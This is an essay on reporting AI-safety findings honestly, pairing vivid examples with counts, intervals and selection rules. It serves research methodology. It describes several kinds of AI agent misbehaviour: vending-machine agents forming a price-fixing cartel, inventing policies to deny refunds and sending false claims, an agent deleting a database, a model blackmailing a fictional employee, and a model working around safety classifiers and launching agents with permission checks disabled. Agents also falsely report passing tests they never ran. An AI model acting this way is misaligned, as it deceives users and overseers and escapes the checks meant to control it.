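In communication research, an exemplar is a case that illustrates a wider phenomenon, and base-rate information is statistics about the whole group. Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) describe "exemplification effects", in which exemplars influence people's opinions, and their sense of what others think, more strongly than base rates do. Much of this research comes from Dolf Zillmann, Hans-Bernd Brosius and their colleagues. The usual explanation is that people find cases much easier to understand and recall than statistics.

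For *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Zillmann and Rhonda Gibson prepared several versions of a magazine report on carjacking. The versions differed in how much the example cases distorted the problem, from minimally to extremely, and in whether the base rate was precise or imprecise. This design can separate the effect of unrepresentative cases from the effect of vague numbers. A team could test a draft of its own paper similarly, by giving colleagues the same rate with different examples and asking how many false reports they would expect in the next 1,000 runs.

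A picture can affect how readers remember and judge a balanced text. In *Negative Affect as a Mechanism of Exemplification Effects*, participants read an article with conflicting arguments about the risks of vaccination. They saw it with a photograph illustrating the risk of having the vaccine, a photograph illustrating the risk of going without it, or no photograph. Illustrating the risks of vaccination led readers to recall the two sides unevenly and influenced how they perceived the risk. A screenshot of one alarming transcript could plausibly have the same effect on readers of an otherwise careful results section.

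The evidence on persuasion is less uniform. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002) describes a review of 19 studies. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics in 13, statistics were in two, and four found no significant difference. But this tally doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it gives a small study the same weight as a large one. Baesler and Burgoon had also pointed out that the anecdotes were often longer, clearer and more vivid than the statistics, so their advantage may have come partly from better writing. Some later studies have found anecdotes more persuasive, and others have found statistics more persuasive.

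Statistics influence people even when they have also read examples. In *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000), every group received the same examples. One group also received statistics supporting the same position as the examples, another received statistics supporting a different position, and a third received none. The statistics substantially affected readers' judgements. Printing the rate is therefore worthwhile, though it may not fully offset a badly chosen example.

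Readers can more easily picture the printed example as one of five cases when the rate is written as "five in 1,000 runs" rather than "0.5%". A paper that compares several rates should use the same base for all of them, because "1 in 200" is a higher rate than "1 in 1,000" even though its second number is smaller. Like a percentage, "five in 1,000" doesn't show the sample size, so the paper should keep the original count beside it, as in "six of 1,200 runs, or five in 1,000".

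### Ape language, AI scheming and severe harm

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The most famous subject was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected examples like this but did not establish how often an impressive combination would occur by chance.

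The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers unknowingly prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repeated demand for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funding for the field collapsed. The story about the swan was still true, but the complete record changed what it was evidence for.

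Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming is repeating some of these mistakes. They acknowledge that most of the papers report percentages, but say that discussion tends to focus on a few striking transcripts and that people who cite the papers often leave out the caveats. They recommend that researchers who present examples also report how many times they saw the behaviour and clearly describe the circumstances.

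That advice is sound, although their own paper doesn't fully follow it. The paper supports its criticism with selected studies and says that "many" claims rest on anecdotes, without counting how many scheming papers have this fault. Sandelowski warned against this kind of verbal counting.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that researchers should accept weaker evidence and act before it is too late, because scheming could be catastrophic. They answer that letting the stakes influence an assessment of the evidence encourages groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that isn't credible damages the whole field.

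A decision depends on how harmful an event would be as well as how often it happens. Suppose a company confirms that its agent once deleted a customer's database. If a safeguard costs $10,000 and another deletion would cost $5 million, the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the chance of a deletion by more than 0.2 percentage points. The company can reasonably buy it while admitting that it doesn't know how often its agent deletes databases.

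Kirgis and colleagues accept a few identified incidents as enough for safety monitoring, and they explain which coding errors matter most for each purpose. A search for deleted databases should be designed to miss as few cases as possible, because it will produce few flags and researchers can easily check each one by hand. Testing whether a behaviour predicts success requires a better calibrated classifier, and both false alarms and missed cases can make a causal claim wrong.

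The two papers are closer than they may appear. Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec co-wrote both. Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the Kirgis paper and three of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. A sensible reading of the two papers is that one verified incident can justify an investigation or a safeguard, but a claim about what a model tends to do requires repeated trials and a comparison.

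### One simulated market, in cases and in counts

Two studies of AI agents that run vending machines show what examples and rates each contribute. Eugene Soltes, Lukas Petersson and Harper Jung described examples of the agents' misconduct. Li and colleagues, including Petersson, later measured how often the agents' emails to each other were misaligned. They say the earlier study used the same collection of records from Vending-Bench Arena but did not quantify prevalence.

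The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes some of the cases that Soltes and Jung found. Agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns and refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation. Three agents formed a price-fixing cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered another undercutting the agreed prices, which it called a "declaration of war".

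These cases include kinds of misconduct that the later study could not have found, because Li and colleagues coded only emails between agents, not replies to customers. The cases also suggest that one cause was the fee agents paid for the text they generated while reasoning. The agents' logs showed that they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. A researcher could test this explanation by changing the fee and counting the refunds.

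Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned. About 65% of those contained false factual claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, and only about 21% involved collusion. That is roughly 68 collusive emails, or 2.6% of the total. A reader given only the cartel example would probably guess that price-fixing was the agents' main offence.

Counting also let Li and colleagues look for patterns that striking cases alone could have suggested but not established. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, though this association was weaker with other judges. Misaligned emails also became less common as the year went on, which the researchers had not expected.

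The studies seem to disagree about intent. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents' misconduct "was not an accident" but a deliberate way to maximise profit. Li and colleagues found explicit intent in the available reasoning behind 33 of 87 emails involving collusion, manipulation or threats, but behind none of 131 emails with false factual claims. These are minimum figures, because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning. The agents may well have formed their cartels deliberately but got their payment records wrong by mistake. If so, "deliberate" would be a fair caption for the cartel but not for misaligned emails in general.

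Cases like these are often cited without a rate. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper, cites a report that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in the simulation and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The paper uses this to show that collusion can arise without anyone designing it. One case is enough to support that claim, but it is little evidence of how other models behave.

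In September, Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reported that three newer models all deceived suppliers but none colluded (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). The finding of no collusion also needs its denominator, because the models competed in only four games. Seeing no collusion in four independent games is compatible with a true rate of up to 53% of games.

### Choosing the examples

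If readers judge frequency partly from examples, the examples should be representative unless the author clearly labels them otherwise. The simplest way to do this is to number the confirmed cases and pick some at random. In the invented study, 12 of the judge's 18 flags were false, so an example picked from all the flags, rather than from the confirmed cases, would probably show an honest agent.

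Suppose one of the six confirmed cases contains a fabricated test log and the other five each contain only a careless sentence. If the team draws two cases at random, it will draw the fabricated log a third of the time. A team that picks the two most interesting cases will include it every time, and readers may think half the cases are that serious. With only six cases, the team could also print all of them in an appendix.

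Random selection can miss an important form of the behaviour. Three random draws from the misaligned emails in the vending-machine study would include no collusion about half the time. When a code covers several distinct forms, it is better to draw examples at random from each form and state how common each is.

Typical cases don't show where the code's boundary lies, so readers also need a borderline case and a near miss. Dubois and colleagues recommend that researchers who are exploring logs look at cases that only just passed or failed. Such cases are just as useful to readers. For the invented study, the set might look like this:

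| Example | What the agent did | What it reported | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed case | Ran no tests | "All tests pass." | Counted |
| Borderline case | Ran a syntax checker but no tests | "All checks pass." | Not counted, after the engineers disagreed |
| Near miss | Ran no tests | "The tests should now pass." | Not counted, because it is a prediction |

Readers can use the borderline case to apply a different rule if they know how many such cases there were. If two of the rejected flags were like this one, counting them would raise the total from six to eight of 1,200, and the rate from 0.5% to 0.67%. The near miss shows that the team did not count every optimistic sentence as a false report.

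The team should write down its selection rule before looking for good quotations, and publish the rule with the examples. "We drew two of the six confirmed cases at random and chose the borderline case and near miss to illustrate the definition" is enough. If the team can't publish a randomly drawn case, perhaps because the case contains a customer's data, the team should draw again and say so.

### A poor caption and a good one

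People often copy an example into a slide or a news story without the surrounding text. The caption should therefore contain whatever a reader needs to avoid misunderstanding it. A poor caption for the invented study might be:

> The agent lies to users about its tests. Here it claims that they all passed.

This describes one run as if it were a habit. "Lies" also implies an intention to deceive, which a missing test command cannot establish. Readers don't know whether the team found six such cases or 600, how it chose this one, or what the user had asked for. A better caption would be:

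> We picked this false test report at random from the six confirmed in 1,200 runs (0.5%) on 60 programming tasks. The user asked for a bug fix and did not mention testing. The log contains no test command. We cut 12 lines of file names where marked. The full transcript is under run 417.

The word "confirmed" matters because the judge may have missed some cases. The range for the true total can go in the main text, along with anything else that applies to every example.

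Li and colleagues illustrate explicit collusion with an email in which one agent invites another to align prices, suggesting $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Their caption lists the models that sent and received the email and its number in the records, so anyone with access to them can find it. They could also have reported that this was one of 325 misaligned emails among 2,583 and explained why they chose it.

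### Edited excerpts and searches for the worst case

Agent transcripts are usually too long to print, so almost every published example is an edited excerpt, and editing can reverse the meaning of the original. Suppose a user writes, "Don't run anything, just draft the message we'd send if the tests passed." An excerpt with only the agent's reply, "All tests pass", would look like a false report, even though the agent did what the user asked.

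An excerpt should therefore include the instruction that led to the behaviour, any relevant restrictions, and the actions that show whether the agent's statement was true. Dubois and colleagues suggest examining about five turns before and after a moment of interest, which is a good starting point for deciding what to print. Authors should mark every cut and say roughly what they removed. The email in Li and colleagues' paper appears with an extract from the sender's reasoning, but an ellipsis in the middle of the extract leaves readers unable to tell whether the missing words were about restocking or about whether price-fixing was allowed.

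Some context never appears in the transcript. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. According to the experiment's supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. A caption for the blackmail message should mention this, because readers would otherwise assume that the model had easier options.

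Researchers who quote interviews often change details to protect participants. They should say what kinds of details they changed, and if a quotation combines several people's words, they should label it as a composite.

Searching for the worst case makes sense when the aim is to find dangerous behaviour, but the result depends on how many runs are searched. Suppose two models each fabricate a test log in one of every 10,000 runs. One team searches 1,200 runs of the first model, and another searches 100,000 runs of the second. The first team's sample has an 11% chance of containing a fabricated log, while the second team's almost certainly contains one. If each team publishes its worst example, the second model will probably look more dangerous, although the two behave identically.

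If the team chose a case for its severity, the caption should say so. It should also say how many transcripts the team searched, how they searched them, and whether they tried to provoke the behaviour. For the invented study, the caption could begin: "The most serious of six confirmed cases in 1,200 runs, and the only one with a fabricated log." The team should print this case separately from the randomly chosen examples, so that readers don't take it for a typical one.

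## Writing the results table and judging someone else's

The invented team can now publish its result of six confirmed false test reports in 1,200 runs.

### The finished table

Four of the six confirmed cases come from one task and two from another. The table also has a row for deleting a test file, a behaviour that never appeared.

| Code and definition | Unit | Eligible n | Flagged | Confirmed | Rate | 95% interval and method | Tasks affected | Audit |
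|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False test report: the agent reports tests as passed that it did not run | Run | 1,200 | 18 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.9% (Wilson, adjusted for clustering by task) | 2 of 60 (4 and 2 cases) | No cases in a random 300 of the 1,182 unflagged runs, which leaves room for about 12 missed cases |
| Deleted test: a test file present at the start of the run is missing at the end | Run | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Up to 4.9% (one-sided, counting each task as one observation) | 0 of 60 | None needed, because a program compared the files in every run |

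The paragraph of results could read:

> We ran the agent 20 times on each of 60 programming tasks, drawn at random from a public set of 500. An LLM judge flagged 18 of the 1,200 runs for a false test report. Two engineers read all 18 and confirmed six (0.5%; 95% interval 0.1% to 1.9%, allowing for clustering by task). Four of the six came from one task and two from another. The engineers also read a random 300 of the 1,182 unflagged runs and found no false reports, so the judge may have missed up to about 12. The interval does not allow for missed cases. No run deleted a test file (95% upper limit 4.9%). We defined both behaviours before the runs began.

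The table shows the 18 flags so that readers can see how many were false. It gives no percentage for them because someone would quote the 1.5%, even though two-thirds of the flags were false.

One more confirmed case would raise the rate from 0.50% to 0.58%, so a second decimal place would suggest more precision than the data have. Rounding the interval of 0.13% to 1.91% to whole percentages would give "0% to 2%", which suggests the behaviour may not exist, although the engineers have six examples of it.

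If the runs were independent, the interval would be 0.2% to 1.1%. The reported interval is wider because two-thirds of the cases are in one task, as the column of affected tasks shows. This makes the 1,200 runs only about as informative as 360 independent ones.

"Leaves room for about 12" is an upper limit, so the team shouldn't write that the judge missed 12 cases. Any missed cases would move the whole interval up, so the true rate could be higher than 1.9%.

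The eligible n assumes that every run ended with a report. Leaving out 48 runs that timed out would not change the rounded rate.

For deleted tests, the upper limit would be only 0.25% if the runs were independent. With no cases, we can't tell from the data how alike the runs on each task are, so the table gives the more cautious limit.

### What reporting standards require

More than 150 journals endorse the EQUATOR Network's *SRQR* (2014), a general guideline for reporting qualitative research. *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Qualitative Primary, Qualitative Meta-Analytic, and Mixed Methods*, by Levitt, Bamberg and colleagues, presents the American Psychological Association's standards, JARS-Qual. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI's dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and they consider many of these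 criteria relevant to other subjects.

| What authors should report | SRQR (summary of items) | JARS-Qual | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | "the number and relevant characteristics of participants, documents, or events" | "the numbers of participants/documents/events analyzed" | The number of test items used, and the total if the full test is longer |
| Selection | "how and why research participants, documents, or events were selected" | The selection process, the criteria for inclusion and exclusion, and any dropout | How evaluators chose a subset of items |
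| Coder agreement | No item | Interrater reliability, as one optional way to show consistency | "the level of agreement between human graders", and any comparison of an automated grader with people |
| Uncertainty of a rate | No item | No item | "uncertainty measures" and the number of runs |
| Timing | How the researchers developed their themes | Whether categories "emerged from the analyses or were developed a priori" | Whether score thresholds came "before or after the evaluation was run" |

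Neither JARS-Qual nor SRQR requires a count for each code, which is reasonable because many qualitative studies shouldn't have one. JARS-Qual includes a note to reviewers that findings "may or may not include quantified information". But a paper that does include counts can satisfy every item in the SRQR summary and still report that 30% of participants held a view without saying how many had the chance to express it.

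Studies that turn codes into numbers can also fall under the mixed-methods standards in the same article by Levitt and colleagues. Authors must explain how they integrated their qualitative and quantitative results, for example that "codes, themes are transformed into counts or variables". They must also meet the association's separate quantitative standards. The mixed-methods table has no item on what a 0 means or how often the coders were wrong.

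STREAM comes closest to what a rate needs, but its requirement for checking an automated grader is too weak. A report can get full credit by giving a measure of agreement, such as a correlation. In the model answer, three experts graded a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlated with the automated ones at about 0.8. A grader that gave every response ten points too many could have the same correlation. For a yes-or-no code, the team should report sensitivity and specificity instead.

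The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that automated scoring be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample". That is good advice for common behaviours, but at a rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 200 runs would contain about one case, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The document also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover a rate of false test reports. The draft guideline announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is also for automated benchmarks.

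*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government blog post from ISED with a broader scope, recommends that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals" and that evaluators disclose how much people audited automated measures. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. These are the Wilson limits, although the post doesn't name the method.

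*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a format for publishing records of agent runs, in which every reported number would come with the rule that produced it and a list of the data that the rule left out. For the invented study, that list would include any runs excluded for timing out.

### Codes defined after seeing the data

JARS-Qual accepts codes that emerge during analysis, and discovering them is often the purpose of an interview study. But these codes can bias a rate, because the researcher may have chosen a code for being common in the same sample used to calculate its rate.

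Suppose a team reads 200 transcripts without a codebook and notes anything odd. Twenty unrelated oddities each truly occur in 2% of runs, so each should appear about four times. By chance, the most common one will appear about eight times on average. If the team then codes that oddity, it will report a rate of 4%, twice the true one. The Wilson interval for 8 of 200 is 2.04% to 7.7%, which narrowly excludes the true rate.

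Researchers can also change what a code covers after seeing the results. Suppose two agents each have six confirmed false test reports, and the second also has two borderline cases in which it ran a syntax checker and wrote "All checks pass". Counting those cases makes the second agent look worse, eight to six, while excluding them leaves the agents tied. Either rule is defensible, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the totals can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

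Readers can sometimes tell that a code was written after looking at the data. Its definition may contain an odd detail that matches the paper's best example, or an unexplained threshold such as "more than three turns". Another sign is a long table in which every code has cases, because a codebook written in advance usually includes at least one code with none.

The best remedy is to write the codes from one part of the data and count them in another. The invented team could read the runs from ten tasks, fix its codebook, and calculate rates from the other 50 tasks. It should divide the data by task, because runs on the same task resemble each other. If there is too little data to divide, the team should say that it wrote the code from the same transcripts it counted, and call the rate exploratory.

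*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes the question "What analysis plans, hypotheses, thresholds, and decision rules were specified in advance", and also covers later deviations from the plan. Teams often need to change a definition, as when Dubois and colleagues found refusals that their first version missed. A team that changes a definition should recode every transcript and report the change.

### Checks for someone else's claim

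These checks start with ones that need only an abstract and a calculator. The later ones usually need the methods section.

1. Find the count and the total. A percentage with no n is the first warning, and so is a phrase such as "fewer than 1%". If the total is there, check that the percentage is possible. Twenty runs can produce a rate of 10% or 15%, but never 13%.

2. Add up the shares. If codes exclude each other and the total differs from 100% by more than rounding, at least one figure is wrong. If codes can co-occur and the total is almost exactly 100%, the figures are probably shares of labels and not rates per transcript.

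3. Compare the unit in the abstract with the unit in the table. The wording can change even within a paragraph. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that its mental health tests check whether any of the model's responses in a conversation violates policy. It then defines the score as the share of messages that don't. If 98% of messages comply and each conversation has ten, as few as 80% of conversations may be free of violations.

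4. Compare the interval with the number of tasks. For a rate of 30% in 1,200 runs on 60 tasks, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points if all runs are independent and 11.6 if each task counts once. A published margin of 2.6 shows that the authors ignored clustering, which is a fault if they are making a claim about other tasks. One of McCaslin and colleagues' own model answers may have a similar fault. Its interval of 42.1% to 52.5% is almost exactly what the variation between ten repeats of the same test would give, so it appears to leave out the choice of questions.

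5. Look for an upper limit beside every zero. "Never" and "no instances" are the words to search for. A reader who knows the number of runs and tasks can work out the limit. For 0 of 500 runs on ten tasks, it lies between 0.6% and 26%, depending on how alike the runs on each task are.

6. Find the judge's specificity. A paper that gives only agreement, kappa or sensitivity hasn't shown how many flags are false. Even a judge that made no false flags on 100 known non-cases could have a false positive rate of up to 3%, so it can't support a reported rate of 2% unless people confirmed the flags.

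7. Find out when the authors wrote the code. If the paper doesn't say, look for the signs described above, and treat the rate as exploratory if they are there.

A missing detail may be in an appendix, so failing a check is a reason to look further before rejecting the claim.

### A system card from September 2026

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes two frequency claims about the company's internal use of Mythos 5.1. Monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (automatic checks on what an agent may do) and, more rarely, launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is a single response from the model. Monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly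 malicious actions, or long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight.

The summary states the unit and the setting, describes the behaviour, and adds that the model was trying to complete the user's task. It also reports the zero carefully, as what the monitoring found rather than as a claim that the behaviour never occurred. The card has a section on this monitoring from page 94, so the gaps below are in the summary, which people are most likely to quote.

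The summary doesn't give the number of cases or completions. "Fewer than 0.01%" could describe either one case in 20,000 completions or 900 cases in ten million.

Reporting the rate per completion also makes it look small. An agent may need hundreds of completions to finish one job. If each job takes 200 completions and every case falls in a different job, 0.01% of completions corresponds to 2% of jobs. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended would want the rate per job.

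Many completions probably gave the model no opportunity for some of this behaviour, because it can work around a block only when it meets one. If the model met a block in one completion in 1,000, the same ceiling would allow workarounds in up to 10% of those completions.

The zero is reported with no upper limit, and a reader can't calculate one without the number of completions. If there were a million independent completions and the monitor caught every case, the limit would be about three per million. If the monitor caught one case in ten, the limit would be about 30 per million.

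The summary doesn't give the monitor's sensitivity, but it gives a reason to doubt that the monitor catches every case. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Specificity matters less here, because false flags would make the reported rate too high rather than too low.

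The summary doesn't say when Anthropic defined the behaviours. A category as specific as "broken permission hooks" probably came from reading the cases. Defining categories this way is reasonable when the aim is to find incidents, but it makes models harder to compare. In its earlier system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used the same 0.01% ceiling for a different list of behaviours, including attempts to get around network restrictions, and called the rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic may have compared exact figures, but the ceiling alone isn't enough to show that the rates are comparable, because 0.009% and 0.0001% are both below it and the first is 90 times the second.

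OpenAI has been clearer about what some of its rates describe. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it warns that the error rates on one set of tests "are not representative of average production traffic", because it built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card describes a pilot that estimated rates on data resembling ordinary use.

Anthropic could fill most of the gaps in its summary with three sentences:

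> Our monitor covered N completions in M jobs. Staff confirmed C cases across J jobs. When we planted L cases as a test, the monitor caught K.

A reader could use those six numbers to calculate the rates per completion and per job, and a rough upper limit on the rates of behaviours that never appeared.
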